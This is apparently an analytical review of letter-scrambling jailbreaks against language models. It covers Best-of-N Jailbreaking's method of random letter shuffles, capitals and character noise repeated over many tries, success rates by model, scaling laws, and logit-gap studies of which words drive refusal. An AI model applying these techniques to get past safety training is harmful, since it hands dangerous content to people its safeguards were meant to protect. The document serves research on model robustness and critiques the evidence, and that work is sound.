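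Scrambling is most likely to keep the meaning when it makes one swap inside a long, common word, in ordinary prose, and the model is large. It is doubtful that short words keep their meaning, because one swap disturbs more of the spelling. Scrambling does change the meaning of numerals, and of words when the swap produces another word. Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the size that Li and colleagues mostly use to study refusals, sometimes understand a scrambled word but no longer refuse the request. They also fail to understand so many scrambled words that a missing refusal may only mean that the model didn't recognise the word.

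## How letter scrambling became a jailbreak

Researchers used letter swaps to make language software fail years before anyone used them against chatbots. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested translation systems on misspelt text. Their simplest edit, "Swap", exchanged two letters in words of at least four letters, turning "noise" into "nosie". "Middle Random" shuffled all the letters except the first and last, and "Fully Random" shuffled every letter.

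They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One system scored 42.5 on clean French text. Its score fell to 17.4 with naturally occurring errors, 10.5 with swaps, 9.7 with shuffled inner letters and 1.7 with fully shuffled words. This system built each word from single characters, so it had no whole-word tokens to break, yet swaps still cut its score by three-quarters. Swaps can therefore do damage beyond breaking tokens.

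A few months later, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) presented DeepWordBug, an attack on programs that sort texts into categories. DeepWordBug estimates which words matter most to the program's decision and makes a small edit to each. In the paper's example, "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". The attack needs no gradients, and the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the length of the text.

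These attacks succeed whenever the software gives a wrong answer. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model understands the altered request well enough to answer it and fails to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explained how this can happen through what they called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form that it never learned to refuse. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applied the idea to encoded requests and to requests split into pieces.

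### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Letter scrambling became well known as a jailbreak in December 2024, when Hughes, Price and colleagues tested it on leading chatbots in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, found the method while testing models that accept speech. Changing only the speed or pitch of a recorded request seldom worked, but sending many random combinations of changes did. The same approach worked with text and images.

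The text version of the attack combines three random edits. It shuffles the inner letters of words longer than three letters, leaving the first and last in place, as in the 2003 email about scrambled words. It also switches letters between capitals and lower case, and occasionally replaces a character with its neighbour in the standard numbering of keyboard characters. "Describe the public garden" might become "DseCribE uHe PbuLic gAdRen", where the u in "uHe" replaces a t. Each try applies new random edits to the original request, and the attack stops when an answer counts as harmful or the tries run out.

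Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, allowed up to 10,000 tries for each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would almost certainly flag at least one in a set of 10,000. To reduce such errors, the researchers excluded answers of 50 words or fewer, answers that only restated the request, and answers in which the model seemed to be decoding the text. They then read every answer that the judge still flagged.

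Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it gave information relevant to the request, even if the information was incomplete. This produces a higher ASR than requiring complete instructions would. The stopping rule lowers the ASR, because a run ended once an answer was flagged. If a person then rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken, although a later try might have worked. They attribute the apparent plateau in their results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this rule.

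The table shows the ASR for six of the models they tested.

| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When the researchers sent each request once without edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one request in 159 (0.6%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. They switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because they expected an attacker to do the same. More than half of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 of 10,000 tries, and the researchers estimated that 100 tries on GPT-4o would cost about $9.

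The method also works in combination with other jailbreaks. Scrambling alone reached an ASR of 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 6,000 tries. When the researchers also preceded each request with a long series of invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, the attack reached the same ASR within a few hundred tries. The invented conversations without scrambling reached only 6%.

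### Whether transposition began as an attack

Belinkov and Bisk swapped letters in 2017, and DeepWordBug applied swaps to selected words in 2018. Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 probe swaps adjacent letters inside safety words, cite Hughes and colleagues when they describe the technique as "originally developed as a jailbreak attack", but the earlier work contradicts this.

Best-of-N also differs from swapping two adjacent letters in a keyword. It alters the whole prompt without choosing keywords, shuffles the inner letters of words, and adds capitals and character noise. It then tries again, up to thousands of times. An ASR of 78% after 10,000 such tries is weak evidence of what one swap in one safety word would do. The results also don't show how much scrambling contributed, because every altered prompt combined all three kinds of edit. Hughes and colleagues do deserve credit for making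 letter scrambling famous as a jailbreak.

Researchers had also used small edits to probe refusals before 2026. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found by accident that one extra space could stop a model from refusing. They placed it at the end of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message and marks where the model's answer should begin. The space raised Vicuna 7B's rate of harmful answers to 100 AdvBench requests from 3% to 100%, while Llama 2 7B's rate stayed at 0%.

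They judged answers by searching for refusal phrases, which was accurate for 74 of the 80 answers they checked by hand. They presented the edit as a probe rather than a practical attack because it requires control of the template.

Every word in these requests kept its normal spelling, so a model can fail to refuse even when no sensitive word is altered. Lin and colleagues traced the effect to training text, where a separate space token usually comes before a number. The extra space led several models to start a numbered list instead of refusing.

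### Why random variation works

A chatbot can give different answers to the same text, so Best-of-N might succeed simply because it tries many times. To test this, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times unedited and compared the results with those from 500 altered versions.

The paper's description of its results lists an attack success rate (ASR) of 56% and a 22-fold improvement for GPT-4o, and an ASR of 68% and a 3.5-fold improvement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models appear to be swapped, because the paper's detailed results for 500 tries list 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet. Altering the text therefore probably raised the ASR 22-fold for Sonnet, from about 2.5%, and 3.5-fold for GPT-4o, from about 19%.

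A second comparison changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At temperature 1, the model samples normally. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs differ only because of small numerical variations in the computation. Resending unaltered text at temperature 0 hardly helped. Best-of-N still worked, though its success rate was lower than at temperature 1, by between 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random edits can therefore replace much of the randomness that sampling normally provides.

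The successful prompts often failed when reused. Hughes and colleagues re-sent each one 100 times at temperature 1. They give an overall success rate of about 20% in their introduction, but report 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. Among the text models, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hughes and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the successful edits and the content of the requests. Models shown lists of successful and failed prompts couldn't identify a difference between them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the edits work by adding variance to the input, and that no particular edit is special. The same method also works on images and speech, which supports this conclusion because changing the pitch of a voice doesn't fragment any words.

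Variance alone can't be the full explanation, though. The formula in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows that if each altered version gets one answer, the chance of breaking a request within N tries depends only on the average success rate across all possible versions. It doesn't matter whether success is spread evenly across the versions or concentrated in a few. Random edits can therefore beat plain resending only if they raise the average.

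Suppose the unaltered request succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and that 99 in 100 scrambled versions never succeed while the other succeeds 30% of the time. Most versions are then less effective than the original, but the average success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.3%. A thousand tries, each with a new scramble, have a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with about 10% for the original text. Variation between versions helps because a success rate close to zero can hardly fall, while a few effective versions can raise the average a great deal. The high success rates of resent prompts on Sonnet fit this account. If all versions had been equally likely to work, a prompt that had worked once would have had no better chance than any other when resent.

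### How success grows with the number of tries

If N independent tries each have the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.002, this is 18% after 100 tries, 86.5% after 1,000 and almost exactly 100% after 10,000. By contrast, the ASR for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already 41% after 100 tries but rose only to 63% after 1,000 and 78% after 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues describe this slower growth with a power law, in which log is the natural logarithm and a and b are numbers fitted to each model:

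−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

A smaller value on the left means a higher ASR, and a larger b means the ASR rises faster as N grows. Two of Sonnet's results are enough to estimate its b. The value on the left is −log(0.41) = 0.89 at N = 100 and −log(0.78) = 0.25 at N = 10,000. It fell by a factor of about 3.6 while N grew by a factor of 100, so 100ᵇ ≈ 3.6 and b is about 0.28.

The same formula predicts the result at N = 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 tries should divide 0.89 by 10^0.28, or 1.9, which gives 0.47. This corresponds to an ASR of about 62%, compared with the measured 62.7%. The formula also comes within one percentage point of Sonnet's results at 50, 250, 500 and 7,200 tries. It predicts that an ASR of 90% would take roughly 220,000 tries, and 99% about a billion.

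Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the curve has this shape. Each request still follows the simple formula for independent tries, but some requests are much harder to break than others. Suppose, for example, that a test set contains four equal-sized groups of requests, with success chances per try of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

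| Tries | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly unbroken to almost completely broken within about two rows. The average rises slowly because the groups break in different rows. If every request instead had the average chance of breaking on each try, about 0.028, 100 tries would break 94% of them.

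A continuous range of difficulties can produce an exact power law, unlike four groups. If the chance of success per try, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average share of requests left unbroken after N tries is the integral of (1 − p)ᴺ over that range, which equals 1/(N + 1). For large N, this is a power law with b = 1.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of requests with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. The share of requests with a success chance below some small p is then proportional to p^b. With b = 0.28, dividing p by ten only halves that share, roughly, so very hard requests remain common enough to slow the change in the average at every stage.

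The evidence suggests that some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of tries each needed and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model tended to be hard on others. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the estimated success chances were concentrated near zero, as a power law requires, for every model except Llama 3 8B. That model's ASR rose faster than a power law because the attack broke every request within the available tries. The estimates for individual requests are rough because Hughes and colleagues stopped each attack at its first success.

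### Limits of the power law

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general formula. For a large number of tries k, the share of requests still unbroken is approximately proportional to:

e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

Here e^(−μ) is the upper limit on a request's probability of getting a safe answer, and ν depends on how many requests are close to that limit. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, the limit is 1 and μ is 0, which leaves only the power law. If even the safest requests sometimes get a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates.

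They found exponential growth when they added strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient to requests for Llama 3.2 3B. With these strings, the probability of a safe answer was at most about 0.9 for any request, so the chance that 50 tries would all give safe answers was at most about 0.5%. For a stronger OpenAI model under attack, growth stayed close to a power law. These experiments repeatedly sampled answers to optimised prompts, so they don't show how letter scrambling affects μ.

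Biroli questions both the fixed power law and the later exponential growth. Any real test set has a hardest request, and once the attack has broken nearly all the others, that request alone determines the end of the curve. The invented example above shows this pattern, with about 9% of its requests unbroken after 10,000 tries but only 0.001% after 100,000. Biroli tested samples of different sizes from a set of 400 AdvBench requests and found that the exponential stage began later in the larger ones. The exponential stage may therefore reflect the size of the test set more than a property of the model.

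In the same experiments, b also changed, rising from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred. Part of this rise comes from how Biroli measures success. He fits the share of requests still unbroken, while Hughes and colleagues fit −log(ASR), and the two are nearly equal only when the ASR is high. On Sonnet's results, the exponent rises from 0.20 between 100 and 1,000 tries to 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000 with Biroli's measure, but barely changes with the original measure, from 0.28 to 0.27. This difference can't explain a rise to more than 2, because nearly every request had been broken by then and the two measures were almost equal.

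Other differences make it hard to apply Biroli's results directly to chatbots. The language models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to token vectors instead of editing letters, although a smaller test with character edits supported the same general model. The main judge was also unreliable. In a blind check of answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, people agreed with only 14% of the judge's "harmful" labels. When Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, whose labels people agreed with 79% of the time, b still rose with the number of tries.

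The power law therefore usefully summarizes results within the tested range but is a weak basis for predictions far beyond it. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the ASR at 10,000, their text forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They also suggest that Best-of-N may eventually break any request. Their data can't establish this, because a request that has failed 10,000 times could have a tiny chance of success or none at all.

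### Tests on newer models

The original experiments tested models from 2024. In the 2025 conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues add that the attack is similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 13 ways of disguising or reframing a request, grouped by the type of defence each was meant to evade. The group closest to letter scrambling targeted defences that look for literal words in the input. Across 3,312 tests, these attacks had the lowest success rate, at 13%. Attacks aimed at defences that check the model's output succeeded 72% to 79% of the time.

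These percentages are weighted by severity and include partial credit for responses that reveal some harmful information, so they are not directly comparable with the ASRs for Best-of-N. Across all 13 techniques, the weighted figure was 52.7%, while the ordinary ASR was 22.6%.

The low result for literal disguises suggests that these 2025 models handled a single disguised request fairly well, but it doesn't show how they would respond to thousands of randomly altered versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked robust when it received each request once, with an ASR of 0.6%, but Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of the same requests within 100 tries.

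## Measuring whether a model recognises a sensitive word

Best-of-N alters a whole prompt at once, so a successful attempt doesn't show which change mattered. To test whether a refusal depends on a particular word, researchers alter only that word and check whether the model refuses less often. In this sense, a model recognises a keyword when its refusal depends on that word. The definition covers only behaviour, so if a model can name a scrambled word but doesn't refuse, it has failed to recognise the word by this measure.

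"How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but a model may refuse it because of the word "kill". Suppose that a model refuses in 60 of 100 sampled answers. It refuses 20 times when "kill" becomes "klil", and 55 times when "Python" becomes "Pyhton". With these invented figures:

keyword effect = (60 − 20) − (60 − 55) = 35 percentage points

Subtracting the result of scrambling a neutral word removes the general effect of having a typo in the prompt. This works only if the two edits are equally disruptive, which is hard to ensure. One word may break into more tokens than the other, or matter more to the meaning of the question.

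### The logit gap

Counting refusals takes many answers, and the count can't register any change if a model refuses every time both before and after the edit. Li and colleagues instead measure the logit gap, which takes one forward run of the model:

gap = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any compliance token

Their refusal tokens are "I", "Sorry", "As", "No", "Unfortunately" and "cannot", and their compliance tokens are "Sure", "Okay", "Here" and "Step". They treat a positive gap as a sign of refusal.

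Suppose "I" has a logit of 21, "Here" has a logit of 14, and every other token on the two lists scores lower. The gap is 7, so "I" is e⁷, or about 1,100, times as probable as "Here". After a letter swap, "I" falls to 16 and "Here" rises to 17.5. The gap is now −1.5, and "Here" is about 4.5 times as probable as "I". If the swap had instead lowered "I" to 19 and left "Here" at 14, the gap would have shrunk to 5 and the model would almost certainly still refuse, so the gap can show that a refusal has weakened before any answer changes.

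*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) introduced the measure and used it to compare models before and after safety training on 520 AdvBench prompts. In each of three model families, safety training widened the gap on at least 97.5% of the prompts, by an average of 5.0 to 11.6.

The choice of tokens is questionable. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined answers to questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, which supports the refusal list. But the compliant answers most often opened with "The" (31%) and "To" (28%), and neither is on Li and colleagues' compliance list. A model could be about to answer with "The" while the gap is still positive. Most HarmBench prompts are requests for instructions rather than facts, so compliant answers to them may open differently.

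Li and colleagues tested how well the gap separates refused prompts from answered ones, using 100 HarmBench prompts for each of four models. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 for Qwen 3 4B, 0.80 for Mistral 7B and 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Pooling all the results gives 0.84. Llama's high figure is based on only 12 answered prompts.

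A good AUC doesn't mean zero is the right threshold. Mistral 7B had a positive gap on all 50 unaltered prompts in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, but in another it failed to refuse 96 of 200 unaltered prompts.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), an independent team at Chung-Ang University, found a weaker relationship with a similar measure. They tested four models under three kinds of jailbreak, none of which scrambles letters. Their measure is the average of the ten highest compliance logits minus the average of the ten highest refusal logits. Measured before the first token of the answer, it predicted attack success with a pooled AUC of 0.68. Averaging it over the first five tokens raised the AUC to 0.77.

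The early margin worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, where the AUC was 0.70 to 0.94 depending on the attack, than on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it was 0.51 to 0.62. Llama's two highest values come from attacks that succeeded only three and five times. Both teams therefore found the first-token signal informative for Llama and poor for Qwen 2.5. Park and colleagues also found that the average early margin favoured compliance in all twelve pairings of model and attack, including two in which only 5% of attacks succeeded. The zero point depends on the word lists, so a change in the gap is easier to interpret than its sign.

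### Half a million single-letter changes

Li and colleagues used this measure to map which letters in a prompt affect refusal. They replaced each character in 50 HarmBench prompts, one at a time, with every lower-case letter, making about 520,000 changes across four models. Every change altered the tokens, but few had much effect on the gap.

| Model | Changes that moved the gap by more than 1 | Positions with at least one such change |
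|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 25% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 35% |

Google's Gemini model labelled the safety words in each prompt without access to the gap measurements. Li and colleagues report that the sensitive positions consistently fell in these words, while at least three-quarters of the positions in neutral words had almost no effect. Whether an altered token sequence disturbs refusal therefore depends on which word is altered.

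The last column of the table complicates the pattern. Judging by the number of changes, the prompts averaged about 100 characters, so between 35 and 63 positions in a typical prompt were sensitive, which is more letters than one or two keywords usually contain. This is partly because a position counted as sensitive if any one of about 25 replacement letters moved the gap by more than 1.

That threshold is also low, since the average gap on unaltered prompts was 9.0 for Mistral 7B, 13.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 15.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. A fall of 1 normally leaves refusal far ahead, and the threshold counts increases as well as decreases. The sweep shows where refusal is sensitive to spelling, but most of the changes it counts would not have stopped a refusal. It also did not include any transpositions.

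### Safety words against neutral words

A second experiment measured refusals in actual answers. Li and colleagues ran a version of Best-of-N that altered only one word per try, always a safety word in one condition and always a neutral word in the other. They used 200 HarmBench prompts with up to 200 tries each, and counted an answer as a success if it contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | Safety word, 1 try | Neutral word, 1 try | Safety word, 200 tries | Neutral word, 200 tries |
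|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 34.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.9% | 6.3% | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 1.8% | 47.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 40.9% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 11.4% | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.1% | 1.9% | 30.4% | 12.1% |

Altering a safety word removed more refusals than altering a neutral word on all six models. After 200 tries, the ratio between the two ranged from 1.3 on Gemma and Mistral to 3.1 on Llama. Li and colleagues' main text gives a range of 1.2 to 1.9, which doesn't match their detailed results. The percentages seem to cover only prompts that the model refused when unaltered. Mistral refused just over half of the unaltered prompts, so its first-try score could not otherwise be as low as 11.4%. If so, each sample has fewer than 200 prompts, and the paper's confidence intervals, which assume 200, are somewhat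 too narrow.

The result is less consistent when Gemini judges whether the answers are harmful. Changing safety words produced more harmful answers than changing neutral words on four of the six models. There was no difference on Mistral 7B, and changing neutral words produced slightly more on Qwen 2.5 72B. The table is based on a search for refusal phrases. Some of the advantage it shows may therefore come from models that no longer understood the request.

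Altering a neutral word also removed refusals surprisingly often, at least with 200 tries. On Gemma, it did so for about two-thirds of the prompts. Random sampling of answers can't explain this, because the models ran at temperature 0. One possible reason is that models learn to associate refusal with more than the obviously harmful words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training requests, removed the explicitly harmful words and treated the remaining phrasing as a possible cue for refusal. In the models' internal representations, harmless questions that were wrongly refused were more similar to these leftover phrases than harmless questions that were answered.

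Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, give direct evidence that ordinary phrasing can affect refusal. In 57 prompts, they identified short phrases that contributed to refusals, such as "what steps", and deleted them. Refusal rates fell by 4 to 50 percentage points across eight models. Some of the fall may be justified, because deleting a phrase can change the request. Even so, a list of neutral words chosen by meaning alone evidently misses some of the cues that models use.

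### Comparing kinds of edit

If fragmentation of safety words causes the effect, edits that leave those words whole should have a smaller one. On Qwen 3 4B, Li and colleagues' Unicode edits, which leave words unsplit, moved the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for an inserted space. This supports the fragmentation account, but the Unicode edits still had almost half the effect of the spaces, so something other than splitting must contribute, perhaps the presence of unusual characters. The comparison covers only one small model, and both averages are small compared with a typical gap.

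The result most specific to scrambling comes from the same model. Li and colleagues made 20 random alterations of each prompt and recorded whether any turned the gap negative. In a separate test on 200 prompts, they used Gemini to judge whether each kind of edit led to a harmful answer.

| Edit | Prompts with a flipped gap | Prompts with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 88% | 0.5% |
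| Digits in place of letters | 65% | 2.5% |
| Random capitals | 41% | 2.5% |
| Inserted spaces | 29% | 0.5% |

Scrambling flipped the first-token signal more often than any other random edit, but only one prompt in 200 produced a harmful answer. With so few successes, the ranking in the last column is unreliable. One success in 200 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.8%, so scrambling may produce harmful answers at least as often as capitals. The gap between the two tests' results, 88% and 0.5%, is too large to be due to chance, even though the tests used different procedures.

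Li and colleagues attribute the order of the flip rates to how reliably each edit splits safety words, but the order could equally reflect how hard each edit makes the text to read. Qwen 3 4B could name only 35% of the fragmented words in the earlier comprehension test. A model that can't read a request is unlikely to begin its reply with "I cannot", but it also can't give the harmful instructions requested. In one published reply, this model called a heavily altered request unclear, and neither refused nor helped. In another, it remarked on an apparent typo but guessed the intended word and partly answered.

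### From a flipped gap to a harmful answer

Li and colleagues' experiment with inserted spaces gives a better estimate of how often a flipped gap leads to harm, because it measured both the gap and the model's answer on the same prompts. A program searched for insertions that lowered the gap, rather than placing spaces at random. Depending on the model, it turned the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the prompts that had started with a positive one. This mostly shows that the search worked, since its aim was to lower the gap.

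Of 167 answers that followed a flip, Gemini classified 30 (18%) as fully harmful and 50 (30%) as partly harmful. Li and colleagues add the two together and report that 48% of flips led to "genuinely harmful" outputs. That is a high estimate, because the partly harmful answers address only part of the request and carry significant caveats.

| Model | Flipped prompts | Fully harmful | Fully or partly harmful |
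|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 26% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 26% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 41 | 7% | 29% |

Even by the generous standard, more than half of the flips led to no harmful answer. The model may have refused a few words later, misunderstood the request or given only general information. A negative gap shows only that refusal no longer leads at the first token, so judging harm still requires reading the answer.

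The judging also adds uncertainty. Gemini judged only the first 300 characters of each answer, which can be enough to detect a refusal but may miss harmful details further on. When three judge models rated the same 180 answers from Llama 3.1 8B with various defences, pairs of judges agreed 79% of the time on average. Their estimates of the ASR for a single version of the model differed by up to 18 percentage points, and Li and colleagues had no human ratings to check them against. All three judges ranked the versions in roughly the same order, so comparisons between versions are more reliable than the absolute rates.

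### Lost keyword, confusion or odd text

A lower refusal rate after scrambling has at least three possible explanations. The model may understand the request but no longer respond to the sensitive word, it may not understand the request, or it may react to strange-looking text in general. Scrambling a neutral word for comparison helps test the third explanation but not the second, because scrambling the sensitive word is more likely to hide what the request is about.

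To rule out confusion, an experimenter can ask the model in a separate conversation which word it sees, and count only the prompts it reads correctly. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of check when they inserted unrelated harm words into prompts, keeping only the cases in which Qwen 3.5 4B could name the out-of-place word with a probability above 90%. Refusal still rose by 31 percentage points when the word was at the start, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end. Li and colleagues tested comprehension on 20 separate words, so their results don't show which of the lost refusals came from misreading.

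Zhang and colleagues also ran a test without odd spellings. They took harmless prompts that models wrongly refused and replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a correctly spelled synonym. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points in eight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Replacing a word that contributed little changed the rates by at most 2 points. The new prompts contained no typos or strange fragments, so refusal can depend on a particular word even without them.

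The same replacement on harmful prompts lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, but a judge model's harmfulness scores for the answers rose by at most 0.04. Again, lost refusals far outnumbered harmful answers. Some of the synonyms may also have softened the request. Language models, not people, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and no suitable synonym existed for a quarter of the harmful prompts.

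A model can also stop refusing when every word of the request is intact. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) removed the chat-template tokens that normally follow the user's message. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and Qwen 2 7B's from 98% to 81%. The paper also steered the models' internal activations and found that they represent harmfulness partly separately from refusal. A model that doesn't refuse may therefore still have recognised the keyword, and even the harm in the request.

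### Replication and contrary evidence

Li and colleagues work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and their paper is a preprint. They cite *Logit-Gap Steering* as independent validation of the gap, but Tung-Ling Li and Hongliang Liu, who wrote it, also co-wrote the newer paper. No other team appears to have repeated the single-letter sweep or the one-word test. The synonym experiment comes closest, and it supports the claim that individual words influence refusal, but not the claim that scrambling works because of fragmentation.

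*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) offers evidence that keywords mainly cause over-refusal and matter less when a request is harmful. Kwon sorted existing prompts into four groups of 120, by whether they were harmful and whether they contained trigger words from a list fixed in advance. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused every harmful prompt, with or without trigger words. It refused 59% of the harmless prompts with trigger words and 8% of those without.

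A refusal rate of 100% in both harmful groups would hide any keyword effect, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without. Chance could easily produce a 7-point difference between groups of 120, or hide a larger real one.

Kwon also compared different prompts, not altered versions of the same prompt. A prompt with none of the listed words may still contain other, correctly spelt words that make its purpose clear. His results therefore don't contradict the finding that altering a safety word can remove a refusal, but they are evidence against the idea that small models refuse harmful requests merely by matching a short list of alarming words.

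## Why refusal can fail when comprehension survives

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch between two stages of training. During pretraining, a model reads so much messy text that it learns to understand garbled words. Safety training comes later, uses far less text and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. If the harmful requests in that training all have normal spelling, the model learns to refuse when it receives the usual tokens for sensitive words. Scrambling removes those tokens, so the model may answer a request it can still read.

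### Reading fragments

The comprehension tests support the claim that models can read damaged words, although small models miss many of them. To find when in training this ability appears, Zheng and colleagues gave prompts split into single characters to OLMo 2 and Llama-based models from successive stages. Base models, which have had only pretraining, gave garbled answers in which fewer than a third of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. Fluent answers appeared mainly after supervised fine-tuning. Some of the garbled text was on topic, so pretraining probably supplies the understanding and fine-tuning the ability to answer normally.

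This result suggests that Li and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. A lack of fragmented training examples can't be the whole reason refusal carries over less well to fragments, because the fine-tuned models had learned to give helpful answers from canonical token sequences only, and that skill did carry over. Perhaps a refusal often depends on one or two words, while a model can work out how to answer from the rest of the sentence.

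Most of the evidence is also in English. Ghosh and Jyothi found that tolerance of unusual tokens varies widely between languages, models and tasks, and that model strength alone doesn't explain it.

### How much refusal comes from safety training

Li and colleagues measured the logit gap on 50 HarmBench prompts in three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 50 prompts had a positive gap.

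| Model | Base, plain text | Base, chat template | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.6 (41) | −0.3 (17) | +13.6 (49) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 (46) | +1.8 (50) | +15.7 (49) |
| Mistral 7B | +2.6 (49) | +2.6 (50) | +9.0 (50) |

Li and colleagues treat plain text as the fairer test for a base model, because the chat template is a format it hasn't learned. By that comparison, fine-tuning made the gap 3.5 to 9 times as large. The small positive gaps in the base models may not reflect refusal, because the refusal list includes "I", "As" and "No", which begin many more ordinary sentences than "Sure" or "Okay" do.

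Li and colleagues use these figures to reject the rival explanation that rare tokens have weaker associations from pretraining onwards, which would weaken refusal regardless of the safety data. But they measured these gaps on normally spelled prompts. The figures show that fine-tuning produces most of the gap, but they don't explain why fragments reduce it. The table would look the same if fine-tuning had built a strong refusal on representations that were already weaker for rare tokens.

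Counting actual refusals makes base models look less different from chat models. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat fine-tuning reinforced a mechanism that the base model already had. A vector taken from the chat model's activations could both cause and prevent refusals in the base model. The post describes a different pattern in LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT. A commenter on the post pointed out that neither Qwen 1.5 nor Gemma 2 learned from unfiltered web text, so their pretraining may have included text that resembled chatbot answers.

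### What the safety data contain

Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. Their program looked for digits inside words, runs of short fragments left by inserted spaces, and capitals in odd places. It did not check for scrambled letters, so it would have missed words like "musuem" and "graden", as well as ordinary typos, which also fragment words.

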